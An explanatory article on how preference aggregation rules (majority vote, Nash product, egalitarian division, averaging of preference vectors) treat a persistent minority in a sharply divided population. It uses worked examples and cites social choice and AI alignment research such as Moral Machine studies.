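# How preference aggregation treats minorities when opinion is sharply divided

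## Why a fixed minority can lose every vote

Preference aggregation is any procedure that turns many people's preferences into one collective choice, ranking or policy. Examples include elections, committee votes, averaging people's scores, and training a computer model on their judgments. Social choice theorists study these procedures and compare them by what they guarantee to participants, including those in the minority. The choice of procedure matters most to a minority when the population is split into opposed camps.

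In a simple example, ten voters must settle ten yes-or-no questions. Seven belong to one camp and three to the other. Everyone in a camp votes alike, and the two camps disagree on every question. If the voters settle each question by majority, the larger camp wins all ten votes by seven to three. The smaller camp makes up 30% of the population (its group share, written α, is 0.3), but its agreement rate, the fraction of decisions in which the outcome matches what its members want, is zero.

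In *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023) point out that even a fixed majority of 51% gets every decision if its members report the same opinion in every round, while the other 49% act at most as tie-breakers. If two in every hundred voters switched from the majority to the minority, the two groups' positions would reverse.

The losers can also change from one question to the next while the margin stays at seven to three. Suppose voters 1, 2 and 3 lose the first question, voters 2, 3 and 4 lose the second, and so on around the table. After ten questions, each voter has won seven times and lost three times. There are still seventy individual wins and thirty losses in total, but the losses are shared by ten people instead of three.

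The problem lies in the series of votes and is hard to spot in any single one. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, between two options, simple majority is the only decisive rule that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and never makes an option lose because it gained support. Defenders of majority rule, such as the political scientist Anthony McGann, reply that it seldom creates permanent losers, because a losing group can win over members of the winning coalition with a better offer. This describes many parliaments well, but it requires a majority whose members disagree about something. The three voters in our example would have to win over three of the seven, who already get everything they want.

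The fear that a majority will oppress a minority has long been called the "tyranny of the majority". John Adams used the phrase in 1788, and Touro Pressbooks' *Alexis de Tocqueville's Perspective from France* credits Tocqueville with making it popular. In *Democracy in America* (first volume 1835), Tocqueville described the majority and minority as two beings with opposed opinions and interests, and asked where a wronged party could turn when the majority controlled the legislature, executive and jury. He thought American parties put up with this because each hoped to hold the majority's rights itself one day. A fixed minority cannot expect to become the majority. John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) extended the phrase to the pressure of public opinion, which no voting rule can prevent. In a chapter of *Representative Government*, republished by the electoral-reform group FairVote, Mill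 granted that a minority must lose the vote in a deliberating assembly, but he complained that people saw no middle way between giving the smaller number equal power and "blotting out the smaller number altogether".

### What people report

Any middle way has to work with what voters report about themselves, and the forms differ in how much they reveal.

On an approval ballot, a voter marks every option they find acceptable. Offered restaurants a, b and c, someone who would happily eat at a or b but not c marks the first two and leaves c blank. The ballot doesn't show which of the two they like better.

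A ranking lists the options in order of preference, written a ≻ b ≻ c for a voter who likes a best and c least. It does not record how strongly a voter feels, so a voter who barely prefers a to b submits the same ranking as one who hates b.

In a pairwise comparison, a person sees two options and picks one. The largest collection in this literature comes from the Moral Machine, a website that showed visitors a self-driving car that could not avoid an accident. A visitor might have to choose whether the car should stay on course and kill its three passengers, or swerve and kill a man and his dog who are crossing on a red light. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used 18,254,285 of these comparisons from 1,303,778 people, about fourteen each, in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*. Nobody could have ranked all the possible accidents, because their number has no limit.

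A preference vector is a list of weights on the features of options, used to score each option for one person or group. Suppose the features of an accident are the number of pedestrians spared and the number of passengers spared. Outcome x spares one pedestrian and three passengers, and outcome y spares three pedestrians and no passengers. A person with weights (2, 1) scores x at 2×1 + 1×3 = 5 and y at 6, and so prefers y. Someone with weights (1, 2) scores them 7 and 3, and prefers x. Doubling both weights doubles every score without changing the order, so the ranking depends only on the vector's direction.

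People rarely state their weights directly. Noothigattu and colleagues inferred them from comparisons. They assumed that each person's score for an option is a weighted sum of its features plus random noise, and fitted the weights to that person's choices. The fitted vector of weights predicts how the person would rank options they have never seen, which allows a computer to vote on their behalf. *The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) treats known vectors as the best case for fair aggregation, because if good aggregation were impossible even with them, it would also be impossible with poorer data.

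### When a division is sharp

The ten voters form a bipolar split, a division of opinion into two opposed camps of equal or unequal size. The split is sharp when people within each camp hold similar views, the camps are far apart, and few people hold positions in between. A bipolar split differs from plain disagreement, but the usual measure of disagreement does not distinguish them.

The standard index of agreement among voters can give the same score to an electorate split into two opposed blocs and to one with no blocs. *Diversity, Agreement, and Polarization in Elections* (Faliszewski, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, 2023) shows this with three artificial electorates. In an "identity" election, all voters submit the same ranking. In an "antagonism" election, half submit one ranking and half submit its reverse. In a "uniformity" election, every possible ranking occurs equally often. The index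 is calculated by finding, for each pair of candidates, the gap between the fraction of voters who prefer the first and the fraction who prefer the second, then averaging the gaps. It equals 1 for identity and 0 for both antagonism and uniformity.

Their remedy starts from the swap distance between two rankings, which is the number of candidate pairs that the rankings put in opposite order. Find the single ranking with the smallest total distance to all the votes, and call that total κ₁. Then allow two rankings, count each voter's distance to the nearer one, and call the smallest possible total κ₂. If the electorate consists of two tight camps, the second ranking removes nearly all the distance. If opinions are scattered it helps much less. The polarization index is the size of this drop on a scale from 0 to 1:

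P = 2(κ₁ − κ₂) / (number of voters × number of candidate pairs)

The diversity measure adds up the distances that remain with one ranking, two, three and so on, giving later ones less weight. A scattered electorate still has distance left after many rankings, so it scores high.

The same formulas apply to the seven majority voters and the three minority voters if the two camps hold reversed rankings. The best single ranking is the majority's, and each minority voter disagrees with it on every pair of options. With two rankings, one for each camp, no disagreement remains, so P = 2×3/10 = 0.6.

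| Electorate | Agreement index | Polarization index |
|---|---|---|
| Identity: all rankings the same | 1 | 0 |
| Antagonism: half against half, reversed | 0 | 1 |
| Uniformity: every ranking of 8 candidates equally often | 0 | 0.232 |
| Seven against three, reversed | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The uniformity figure is above zero because every ranking in that electorate also appears in reverse. The figure shrinks as candidates are added, reaching 0.024 with 500 candidates.

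A different measure gives the same result for the ten voters. Aranda, Díaz and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal Effort to Consensus (MEC) polarization measure*, place opinions on a line from 0 to 1 and define polarization as the least total movement that would bring everyone to one point. For a hundred people the maximum is 50, with half at each end. A split of seventy to thirty gives 30, again three fifths of the maximum. Consensus then takes the least movement if the thirty move all the way to the seventy's position, which is also what majority voting imposes on them. Aranda and colleagues find this sociologically doubtful when the camps are nearly equal, and they offer a version in which long moves count disproportionately more, so that the meeting point lies near the middle. They prove that even in this version the smaller of two groups bears the greater share of the effort.

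Both polarization measures peak at an even split, so a low score is not evidence that a minority is doing well. When two camps rank the options in opposite orders, the index of Faliszewski and colleagues equals 2α, where α is the minority's share of voters. The index is 0.6 for a minority of 30% and 0.2 for a minority of 10%, but majority voting gives both minorities nothing.

A single number can also fail to show where opinion is split. Ginzburg (2025), in *A Flexible Measure of Voter Polarization*, defines polarization as the shrinking of the centre and lets the researcher choose which position counts as the centre. Between 2008 and 2012, the variance of American voters' self-placement on a left-right scale fell by 0.52%, and the share in the middle of the scale rose from 48.4% to 50.4%. Both changes suggest slightly less polarization, but on Ginzburg's measure it fell around every position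 left of centre and rose around every position right of it.

### The angle between two camps

The angle between two camps' preference vectors measures their disagreement more directly. At 0° the camps weigh everything identically, while at 180° one camp's weights are the exact negative of the other's, so each camp rejects whatever the other prefers.

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, prove that the angle converts into an agreement rate:

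agreement rate = (180° − angle) / 180°

Which of two options a person prefers depends only on the difference between the options' features, and each preference vector divides the possible differences into two halves, one for each answer. If the two camps' vectors are separated by some angle, their halves are rotated by the same angle, so the camps disagree inside two opposite wedges, each as wide as that angle. Out of a full circle of 360°, the two wedges make up a fraction angle/180° of all differences. Baharav and colleagues extend the result from pairs to lists of any length.

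The people with weights (2, 1) and (1, 2) stand about 37° apart, so they should agree on roughly 80% of pairs. They want different outcomes on the other 20%, which are the contested cases. At 90° half of all cases are contested, and at 180° all of them are, as with the ten voters. The formula assumes that the differences between options point in every direction equally often. If real decisions mostly involve the features that divide the camps, more of them will be contested than the formula predicts.

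Measured angles are mostly far from 180°. Baharav and colleagues computed them for three sets of voters whose preference vectors researchers had already estimated:

| Subject of the decisions | Voters | Average angle between two voters | Largest angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car accidents (Moral Machine) | 137 | 21° | 54° |
| Allocation of donated food | 19 | 62° | 110° |
| Priority for donated kidneys | 404 | 57° | 147° |

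The formula implies that two average voters agree on about 88% of pairs in the first set and about two thirds in the others. Directly opposed voters appeared only when Baharav and colleagues discarded all but the two features on which people's views varied most. So the ten-voter example is extreme, at least on these subjects.

However, the average angle, like the agreement index, barely distinguishes a sharply divided population from one with no camps. Among the ten voters, 21 of the 45 pairs are on opposite sides of the divide, at 180°, and the other 24 are at 0°, so the average is 84°. A population spread evenly around a circle averages 90°. The standard deviation of the angles distinguishes the two much better. For their hardest test, Baharav and colleagues kept only samples in which it was at least 65°, which left them with a few widely separated clusters.

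Much of this work concerns automated decisions. Noothigattu and colleagues wanted to use the judgments of 1.3 million people to decide what a self-driving car does when every legal and technical way out has failed. Developers of language models use human judgments on a larger scale through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that a second model, fitted to people's comparisons, scores highly. In both cases the developers combine the judgments once, and the system then applies the result to the same kind of decision perhaps millions of times. Baharav and colleagues call the resulting worry cumulative, because a fixed rule may repeatedly favour some viewpoints and override others. Even a slight advantage adds up, so a camp that prevails in 52 of every 100 contested cases will have won 40,000 more than the other camp after a million cases.

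## Deciding what a minority is owed and how to count it

Many decisions can be shared between a majority and a minority. A town can divide its budget between several projects, a club can alternate between two meeting days, and ten voters with ten questions can let one camp decide some and the other camp the rest. Let p be the fraction of contested decisions that go the majority's way. If the camps disagree on everything, each majority voter is satisfied with a fraction p of the decisions and each minority voter with 1 − p. Three well-known standards each give a different value of p for a 70/30 split.

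### Three ways to divide the decisions

One standard is to maximize the sum of everyone's satisfaction. If seven voters oppose three and the majority gets its way on a share p of decisions, the sum is 7p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + 4p. This is largest at p = 1, where the minority gets nothing. The same is true for a minority of any size, because giving one more decision to the majority always pleases more people than it disappoints.

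Another is to multiply the voters' satisfactions instead of adding them. Economists call the result the Nash product, or Nash welfare, after John Nash, who used a product in his 1950 model of bargaining. For the ten voters it is p⁷(1 − p)³, which is zero if either camp gets nothing. To find the maximum, take the logarithm, 7 ln p + 3 ln(1 − p), and set its derivative to zero:

7/p − 3/(1 − p) = 0, so 7(1 − p) = 3p and p = 0.7

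Each camp's share of the decisions equals its share of the voters because a product responds to percentage changes. At p = 0.7, moving one decision in a hundred to the minority cuts each majority voter's satisfaction by 1/70 and raises each minority voter's by 1/30. In every ten voters, the seven losses of 1/70 and the three gains of 1/30 each total a tenth, so shifting decisions in either direction doesn't increase the product.

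The egalitarian standard is to make the worst-off group as satisfied as possible. That group's satisfaction is the smaller of p and 1 − p, which is largest at p = 0.5. This result doesn't depend on group size, so even a minority of 1% would get half.

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, place all three on one scale of aversion to inequality. Zero aversion gives the sum, a value of 1 gives the product, and infinite aversion gives the egalitarian standard. If r is the degree of aversion and every voter counts equally, the best division for the ten voters satisfies

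p/(1 − p) = (7/3)^(1/r)

At r = 2, for example, the majority gets about 60% of decisions. Someone who finds p = 1 too harsh and p = 0.5 too generous can therefore defend values other than 0.7.

The scale can also be read as an attitude to risk. Suppose someone must choose p before learning which camp they will belong to, with a 70% chance of landing in the majority. The economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls disagreed about how much a person in this sort of position should fear ending up in the minority. Harsanyi argued that a rational person would maximize the average outcome, which here means p = 1. Rawls argued that they would protect themselves against the worst position, which means p = 0.5.

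Arguments that start from groups instead of a single chooser are more favourable to the product. In *Fair mixing*, Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2017) suppose that each of n voters owns a 1/n share of the decision power and that groups can pool their shares. The three minority voters could use their combined 30% entirely on what they want, so they would object to any division that gave them less. The seven would object to anything below 70%, which leaves only p = 0.7. Aziz and colleagues prove that no group, even one whose members only partly agree, can object in this way to the division the Nash product selects. The product also guarantees that if all members of a group like some common option, their average satisfaction is at least the group's share of the population. According to *Approximately Fair and Population Consistent Budget Division via Simple Payment Schemes* (2024), no other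 known rule for dividing a budget among approved projects had both properties.

The egalitarian standard can hurt a united minority when the other voters are scattered, even though it looks generous to minorities when there are two camps. Suppose three of ten voters want a library, and each of the other seven wants a project that nobody else wants. The egalitarian rule splits the budget equally among the eight projects, so the library gets 12.5%. The product gives the library 30% and every other project 10%. The sum gives the library everything because it has the most supporters.

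Aziz and colleagues point out that the egalitarian rule treats any number of voters with identical preferences as one voter, so most of them could stay home without changing the result. They think the rule makes sense for a club that must offer some important training to all its members, but that numbers should matter for public budgets and broadcasting.

Proportional division produces fewer total wins than majority rule, counting one win each time a voter gets their preferred outcome on a question. Majority rule gives the ten voters 70 wins over ten questions. Giving seven questions to the seven-voter majority and three to the three-voter minority produces 7×7 + 3×3 = 58, and an even division produces 50. Proportional division also requires decisions that can be shared between the groups. Aziz and colleagues recommend it for frequent, low-stakes decisions. There may be nothing to divide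 in a rare, high-stakes decision, such as whether to sign a treaty.

### Majority rule and its critics

Defenders of majority rule usually appeal to equal votes, and May's theorem is their best support. The example of the ten voters shows why it holds. Suppose a rule let three "yes" votes beat seven "no" votes. Because the rule treats both options alike, three "no" votes would also have to beat seven "yes" votes. If four of those seven "yes" voters then switched to "no", the "no" side would still have to win, because it was already winning and only gained support. But there would now be three "yes" votes and seven "no" votes, which is the case where the rule was supposed to let "yes" win. This contradiction shows that three votes can't beat seven. May's requirement that extra support break a tie also rules out a draw.

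The theorem applies to a single yes-or-no question that voters settle without using chance, so equal votes do not by themselves require majority rule. *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule* gives the example of drawing one vote at random and letting it decide, which Saunders considers both democratic and egalitarian. Each of the ten voters would have a one-in-ten chance of deciding each question. The minority would win three questions out of ten on average, and its chance of losing all ten would be about 3%. The drawback is that a terrible idea with only one supporter will sometimes win.

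The political philosopher Thomas Christiano uses the term "persistent minority" for a group that always loses, and he distinguishes its complaint from a complaint about oppression. A majority may sincerely try to treat the minority well, but it follows its own idea of good treatment, and the minority never gets to shape their common world according to its own ideas. The three voters could therefore complain of unequal treatment even if all ten decisions were sensible.

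Abizadeh goes further in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy*, arguing that majoritarianism conflicts with political equality itself. In his view, majoritarianism rests on a mistaken idea of power that ignores the power of numbers. Each of the ten voters has one vote, but a member of the larger camp has six allies and a member of the smaller camp has only two.

A majoritarian can answer that nobody is entitled to have other people agree with them. This is a good answer when there is one question to settle, but it is weaker when there are ten, because the voters can then divide the decisions so that both camps win something.

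Among other critics, Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010) that people are owed power over a decision in proportion to their stakes in it. Suppose three of the ten questions affect each minority voter three times as much as they affect each majority voter. If votes are weighted accordingly, the minority has nine votes to the majority's seven on those questions, and wins them. The sum of satisfaction, weighted by stakes, also rises, from 70 when the majority wins all ten questions to 49 + 27 = 76 when the minority wins those three.

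Brighouse and Fleurbaey do not treat strong feeling alone as a claim to extra power, so somebody has to judge whose interests are at stake. They accept equal votes when stakes are roughly equal, which they think is a reasonable assumption for important political elections. Their principle therefore helps a persistent minority only if some questions matter more to it than to the majority. If all ten questions matter equally to everyone, all votes have the same weight, and the three still lose every time under majority rule. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, also want to weight votes, but they argue that Brighouse and Fleurbaey's method faces serious objections. They defend a different criterion, based on personal autonomy.

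A veto protects a minority more directly. In *A Disquisition on Government* (1851), the American politician John C. Calhoun proposed a "concurrent majority", under which a major policy needs a majority within each group it affects. He wanted to protect the slaveholding South against the more populous North. Among the ten voters, a veto would let the three block every change the seven want, but it wouldn't help them win any change of their own. McGann similarly criticizes rules that require more than a simple majority because they protect the status quo, whoever benefits from it. In the US Senate, opponents of civil rights for racial minorities used such a rule to block legislation.

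Mutual vetoes may push the camps to bargain over all ten questions together, but then the result depends on who counts as a party to the bargain. If the two camps bargain as two equal parties, the product of their satisfactions is p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5. If every voter is a party, the answer is 0.7 again. (A milder version, the proportional veto, lets each group block a share of the options that matches its size.)

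### Which compromises people prefer

Philosophers have mostly tested these standards against their own intuitions about a few invented cases. Moore and colleagues wanted to know what other people thought. They recruited American adults through the online task marketplace Mechanical Turk and asked them to imagine a local health department choosing between three proposals. Each proposal would benefit three equally large groups by different amounts, and participants had to pick the "best compromise". In one scenario the benefit was a cheaper medical visit:

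| Proposal | Group A saves | Group B saves | Group C saves | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | $51 | $1 | $1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | $1 | $101 | $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The sum favours proposal two and the product favours proposal three. When every benefit is 1, 51 or 101, Moore and colleagues found such conflicts in only 162 of 19,657 possible scenarios. They used 18 of these, each in four versions, with benefits in money, waiting days, travel time or years of life. Some participants saw only the numbers. Others also saw a bar chart in which area represented the sum, a three-dimensional chart in which volume represented the product, or both charts. Each of the four conditions had 102 participants and produced 216 answers to the scenarios in which the rules conflicted.

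Participants who saw only numbers chose the product's proposal 116 times out of 216 (54%) and the sum's proposal 37 times (17%). Guessing would have given each 33%. In each of the three conditions with charts, participants chose the product's proposal between 145 and 165 times and the sum's between 24 and 38 times.

The results with charts deserve more weight. Moore and colleagues also included scenarios in which the sum and the product favour the same proposal. Participants with charts picked that proposal in 85 to 100 of 132 answers, but those without charts did so in only 56, not far above what guessing would produce.

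Moore and colleagues tested the simpler explanation that people just like equal outcomes, which the example can't rule out because the product's choice there is also the perfectly equal one. They compared the product with a sum that carries a penalty for inequality. Whatever the size of the penalty, participants sided with the product wherever the two rules disagreed. Participants also preferred the product to the rule that maximizes the smallest benefit. This fits earlier experiments by Bruner and by Frohlich and colleagues, in which participants preferred the highest total to the best minimum.

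This is good evidence that many people dislike a compromise that leaves one group with almost nothing. It is weaker evidence for giving a 30% minority 30% of decisions, because all the groups in the main scenarios were the same size. The participants also had no stake in the outcome, and members of a majority might answer differently when asked to give up some of their own decisions.

The choice between sum and product also changes fewer decisions than one might expect from the argument. Moore and colleagues applied both rules to existing collections of moral judgments. The rules led to different decisions in about 1.5% of cases from Value Kaleidoscope, which lists the values for and against actions in everyday dilemmas, and in 0.7% of cases from the Moral Machine. They consider these figures rough because the result depends heavily on how one converts the data into numbers.

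### Preferences that may deserve no share

All three standards accept people's preferences as they are. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI developers should not, because some preferences deserve no influence. They cite a UNICEF estimate that roughly 30% of adults worldwide think a child's upbringing requires physical punishment. If an AI system divided its parenting advice in proportion to opinion, it would recommend hitting children in about three answers in ten. Majority rule can also favor such preferences, since in some countries most people support physical punishment, and in many others most people reject homosexuality.

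Kazeev and Phan propose a fixed floor that no preference can override. An AI system should aim to be competent, within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Above that floor, the system can adapt to local conventions and present a range of views on real trade-offs, such as economic growth against conservation. Kazeev and Phan treat a disagreement as permissible if no external benchmark shows one side to be right and taking either side respects the floor.

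One objection is that a floor lacks democratic legitimacy because the people affected did not choose it. Kazeev and Phan reply that a legitimate procedure can still produce a bad norm, and that majorities have often endorsed discrimination. They add that "aggregate preference" in practice means the preferences of whoever the developers paid to label data.

Another objection is that accuracy, honesty, competence and lawfulness are the values of one culture. Defenders of these standards grant that they are arguing from within a tradition, but argue that each standard is judged by something other than popularity. For example, a statement's accuracy depends on the facts, and whether advice is competent depends on its outcomes.

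Their floor does not clearly exclude their own main example, hitting children at home. They report that this is still legal in more than 130 jurisdictions, so a lawfulness requirement will often permit it. A competence requirement excludes it only if the evidence of harm settles the matter, and a parent may be aiming at obedience rather than the child's health. A floor built on human rights would rule it out more directly, although people would then have to agree on a list of rights. Even a good floor addresses only part of a minority's problem, because it can stop a majority from abusing the three voters but doesn't settle how to divide ten questions on which both answers are acceptable.

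Instead of adding up preferences, contractualists would look for principles that people can justify to one another. In T. M. Scanlon's version, a principle is acceptable if nobody could reasonably reject it. Suppose seven neighbours want loud music every night and three want to sleep. The three can reasonably reject a rule that allows music every night, while the seven would struggle to reasonably reject one that limits it to Saturdays. The neighbours can reach this result without counting heads or putting sleep and music on a common scale. Applied to AI, this means the people affected by a system negotiate the standards it follows.

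One objection to contractualism is that sharply divided people may not agree on anything. Contractualists reply that the standard can be what people would agree to under fair conditions, and that it is easier to agree on a few rules than on a ranking of all outcomes. Kazeev and Phan worry instead that a negotiation may endorse values that violate the floor if some of the parties hold them, so they would fix the floor before any negotiation.

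Contractualism is also closer to aggregation than it seems. Moore and colleagues classify the Nash product as a contractualist method because it models an agreement between parties. When both camps have reasonable views and neither can justify winning every time, dividing the decisions is a natural agreement.

### All cases and contested cases

Whichever standard people choose, they also have to choose which decisions to count. Suppose the majority and the minority want the same outcome in 80 of 100 cases and opposite outcomes in the other 20. Under majority rule, the minority gets its way in 80% of all cases but in 0% of the contested ones.

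| Division of the 20 contested cases | Minority's success in all cases | Minority's success in contested cases |
|---|---|---|
| Majority wins all 20 | 80% | 0% |
| Majority wins 14, minority 6 | 86% | 30% |
| Each camp wins 10 | 90% | 50% |

Majority rule easily passes a test that requires a 30% minority to get its way in at least 30% of all cases. Chandak and colleagues' group guarantees also count all decisions, so majority rule satisfies them in this example even though the minority loses every dispute. Feffer and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring how often the minority wins in contested cases alone.

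Either figure can be calculated from the other. If the camps agree in a fraction A of cases and the minority wins a fraction c of the contested ones, its overall agreement rate is

overall rate = A + (1 − A) × c

An overall rate of 80% means that c = 0 if the camps agree on 80% of cases, but c = 0.6 if they agree on only half, in which case the minority wins most disputes. An overall rate is therefore hard to interpret without A. Anyone who wants a system to look fair can raise the rate by adding questions on which everybody agrees.

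The overall rate is still useful for measuring how well off people are, because a minority that agrees with the majority on most things lives under more decisions it likes than one that agrees on nothing. The contested rate measures how much influence the minority has when the camps want different things, which is the concern behind a claim to a proportional share. Neither rate accounts for how much the minority cares about each decision, so it could win six of twenty contested cases that were the six it cared about least.

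### Measuring inequality between voters

Contested cases are easy to identify when voters form two united camps, but real voters often differ within their camps, and researchers may not know in advance which voters to group together. Chandak and colleagues therefore calculate each voter's satisfaction, the fraction of decisions the voter approves, and summarize the results with three measures.

Average satisfaction is the sum of the voters' satisfactions divided by the number of voters. The 25th percentile is the satisfaction of the voter a quarter of the way up from the least satisfied. Chandak and colleagues used it instead of the minimum because the minimum was often zero. The Gini coefficient measures inequality by comparing every voter with every other:

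Gini = (sum of |Uᵢ − Uⱼ| over all i and j) / (2n × sum of all Uᵢ)

Here Uᵢ is the satisfaction of voter i and n is the number of voters. The coefficient is 0 when everyone is equally satisfied, and higher values mean more inequality.

When the majority wins all ten questions, seven voters have a satisfaction of 1 and three have 0, so the average is 0.7. The 25th percentile is the third-lowest value, which is 0. The Gini coefficient uses the sum of the differences between all pairs of voters, with each pair counted in both directions. Each of the seven differs from each of the three by 1, so the sum is 7 × 3 × 2 = 42. Dividing by 2 × 10 × 7 = 140 gives 0.3.

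| How the ten voters settle ten questions | Average satisfaction | 25th percentile | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same seven win every time | 0.70 | 0 | 0.30 |
| The majority camp wins seven, the minority camp three | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Each camp wins five | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Seven win each time, but the losers rotate | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |

The average is the same whether the same three people always lose or everyone takes turns losing, so it cannot reveal a persistent minority. The other two measures can, but each misses some cases. If only two of the ten voters always lose, the third-lowest satisfaction is 1, so the 25th percentile looks perfect. One of the simulated populations that Chandak and colleagues studied had a minority of this size (20%). The 25th percentile also depends on the software used, and programs that interpolate between neighbouring values would report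 0.25 instead of 0 in the table's first row.

The Gini coefficient, like the polarization index, gets smaller as the minority gets smaller. When one camp wins every question, the coefficient equals the losing camp's share of the population, so a 10% minority that gets nothing produces a coefficient of only 0.1.

Uncontested cases distort all three measures. In the example with 80 agreed cases and 20 contested ones, majority rule gives each majority voter a satisfaction of 1 and each minority voter 0.8. The average is then 0.94, the 25th percentile is 0.8 and the Gini coefficient is about 0.04, which suggest a satisfied and nearly equal population. Leaving out the 80 agreed cases changes these figures to 0.7, 0 and 0.3.

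## What averaging does to a divided population

Some collective choices involve picking a point on a scale, such as a tax rate or a speed limit. Suppose 70% of people want position 0 and 30% want position 1. The median, the position of the middle person when everyone is ordered by preferred position, is 0. The mean is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. The minimax point, which minimizes the largest distance between any person's position and the outcome, is 0.5.

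The median also minimizes the average distance between people and the outcome. If the outcome is x, the average distance is 0.7x + 0.3(1 − x) = 0.3 + 0.4x, which is smallest at x = 0. The mean minimizes the average squared distance. Squaring gives long distances more weight, so the outcome moves towards the minority.

When everyone is at position 0 or 1, the median is the majority's position, as under majority rule, however large the minority is. If the share of people at 1 rises from 49% to 51%, the median jumps from 0 to 1, while the mean moves only from 0.49 to 0.51. The minimax point, like the egalitarian standard, doesn't depend on how many people hold each position, so one person at 1 can move it from 0 to 0.5 even if a million others are at 0.

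### Aggregating value systems by distance

Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, place these methods on one scale. They wanted to combine many people's values into a single set that an AI system could follow. In their model, each person gives every action a score between −1 and 1 for how far it promotes or violates a value such as fairness. Each person also compares the values in pairs. A grade of 0.75 for environmental protection over economic development, for example, expresses a clear but not absolute preference. The method then looks for the consensus number x that minimizes

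(Σ wᵢ |xᵢ − x|^p)^(1/p)

where xᵢ is person i's number and wᵢ is that person's weight. The parameter p (unrelated to the share of decisions called p earlier) can take any value from 1 upwards. At p = 1 the result is the median, which Lera-Leri and colleagues call utilitarian. At p = 2 it is the mean, and as p goes to infinity it becomes the minimax point, which they call egalitarian.

For the 70/30 split, setting the derivative to zero gives

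(1 − x)/x = (7/3)^(1/(p − 1))

This is the inequality-aversion formula from Moore and colleagues' scale, with r = p − 1. The consensus is 0.30 for p = 2, 0.40 for p = 3 and 0.45 for p = 5.

The weights have no effect at the egalitarian end (p = ∞), where only the most distant positions matter. For example, if a city gave extra weight to residents who rarely take part in consultations, it would not change the result there.

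*Aggregating value systems for decision support* (Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the work, illustrates the choice with 25 invented people, most in a tight cluster and a few far away. The consensus starts at the centre of the cluster and moves towards the outliers as p rises. The paper describes the majority's loss as the trade-off for including the minority. In the 70/30 example, the average distance between a person and the outcome rises from 0.3 at the median to 0.42 at the mean and 0.5 at the minimax point.

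In *Finding Our Moral Values*, Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso (2025) recommend p = 1 when people's values are similar, and p = ∞ when views are widely dispersed or a minority needs special care, as with funding for wheelchair ramps. They see no risk of bias towards either side when p is between these extremes, but admit that the right p is hard to find.

When a population is split into two opposed camps, a point between them may satisfy neither. If 30% of a town wants a bridge and the rest don't, spending 30% of the cost doesn't give the minority a bridge they can use, and the majority still has to pay. Suppose 70% of people are at 0 and 30% are at 1, and each accepts any outcome within 0.2 of their own position. The median (0) satisfies the 70%, while the mean (0.3) and the minimax point (0.5) satisfy nobody.

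Some people think security requires gun control, and others think it requires owning a gun. Averaging their judgments may produce a view of security that no one holds. Abia Alonso and colleagues recognize this problem and suggest either reconciling the definitions first or producing a separate consensus for each cluster.

*Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that produces several agreements instead of one. People state how far they are willing to concede, and those whose values are close enough form groups, each with its own agreement. In tests on a Dutch survey about energy policy and on the European Values Study, people were substantially more satisfied with these agreements than with a single consensus. Separate agreements help only if each group can live under its own, which isn't possible for rules everyone must share,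 such as the speed limit on a road.

### Why preference vectors behave differently

Abia Alonso and colleagues point out that a consensus on values doesn't guarantee a compromise in the decisions that follow from it. Averaging preference vectors shows how far those decisions can be from a compromise.

Noothigattu and colleagues proposed this kind of averaging for the Moral Machine. They fitted a vector to each person's answers and averaged the vectors. A self-driving car would then choose the outcome that scored highest under the averaged vector. According to Baharav and colleagues, the few later papers that combine such vectors directly also average them by default.

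When opinions are positions on a line, the average position is the outcome. An average preference vector is instead used to score options, and only its direction affects how they rank. Suppose the majority's vector is (1, 0) and the minority's is the exact opposite, (−1, 0). With a 70/30 split, the average is (0.4, 0). Including the minority shortens the vector from 1 to 0.4 but doesn't change its direction, so the majority wins every decision, as it would if the two camps voted on each one.

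Feffer and colleagues studied other angles. Their model has a majority and a minority with share α. The members of each group have the same preference vector, of length 1, and report it truthfully. The options come at random from a spherically symmetric distribution, one that looks the same from every direction. Their formula for agreement rates therefore applies, and the two groups disagree on a fraction of all pairs equal to the angle between their vectors divided by 180°.

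The average always points somewhere between the two groups' vectors. When the groups agree on a pair of options, the average agrees with both of them. When the average disagrees with the majority, it must therefore be siding with the minority. This gives the minority's share of contested cases:

minority's share = (angle between average and majority) / (angle between minority and majority)

Take a minority of 30% whose vector is 120° from the majority's. If the majority's vector is (1, 0), the minority's is (cos 120°, sin 120°) = (−0.5, 0.866). The average is

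0.7 × (1, 0) + 0.3 × (−0.5, 0.866) = (0.55, 0.26)

The angle between this vector and the majority's is arctan(0.26/0.55), or about 25.3°. The minority therefore wins 25.3/120, or about 21%, of contested cases, well short of its 30% share of the population.

The same calculation for other angles gives these results per 1,000 decisions:

| Angle between the camps | Contested cases | 30% of contested cases | Cases the minority wins | Minority's share of contested cases |
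|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 333 | 100 | 94 | 28% |
| 90° | 500 | 150 | 129 | 26% |
| 120° | 667 | 200 | 140 | 21% |
| 150° | 833 | 250 | 105 | 12.5% |
| 180° | 1,000 | 300 | 0 | 0% |

The minority gets less than its share at every angle between the camps, and the shortfall grows as the camps move apart. Feffer and colleagues prove that a minority making up a fraction α of the population can't turn the average away from the majority's vector by more than arcsin(α/(1 − α)), which is 25.4° for a 30% minority. If everyone reports truthfully, a 30% minority reaches this limit when the camps are about 115° apart. Beyond that angle, it disagrees with the majority more often but wins fewer cases.

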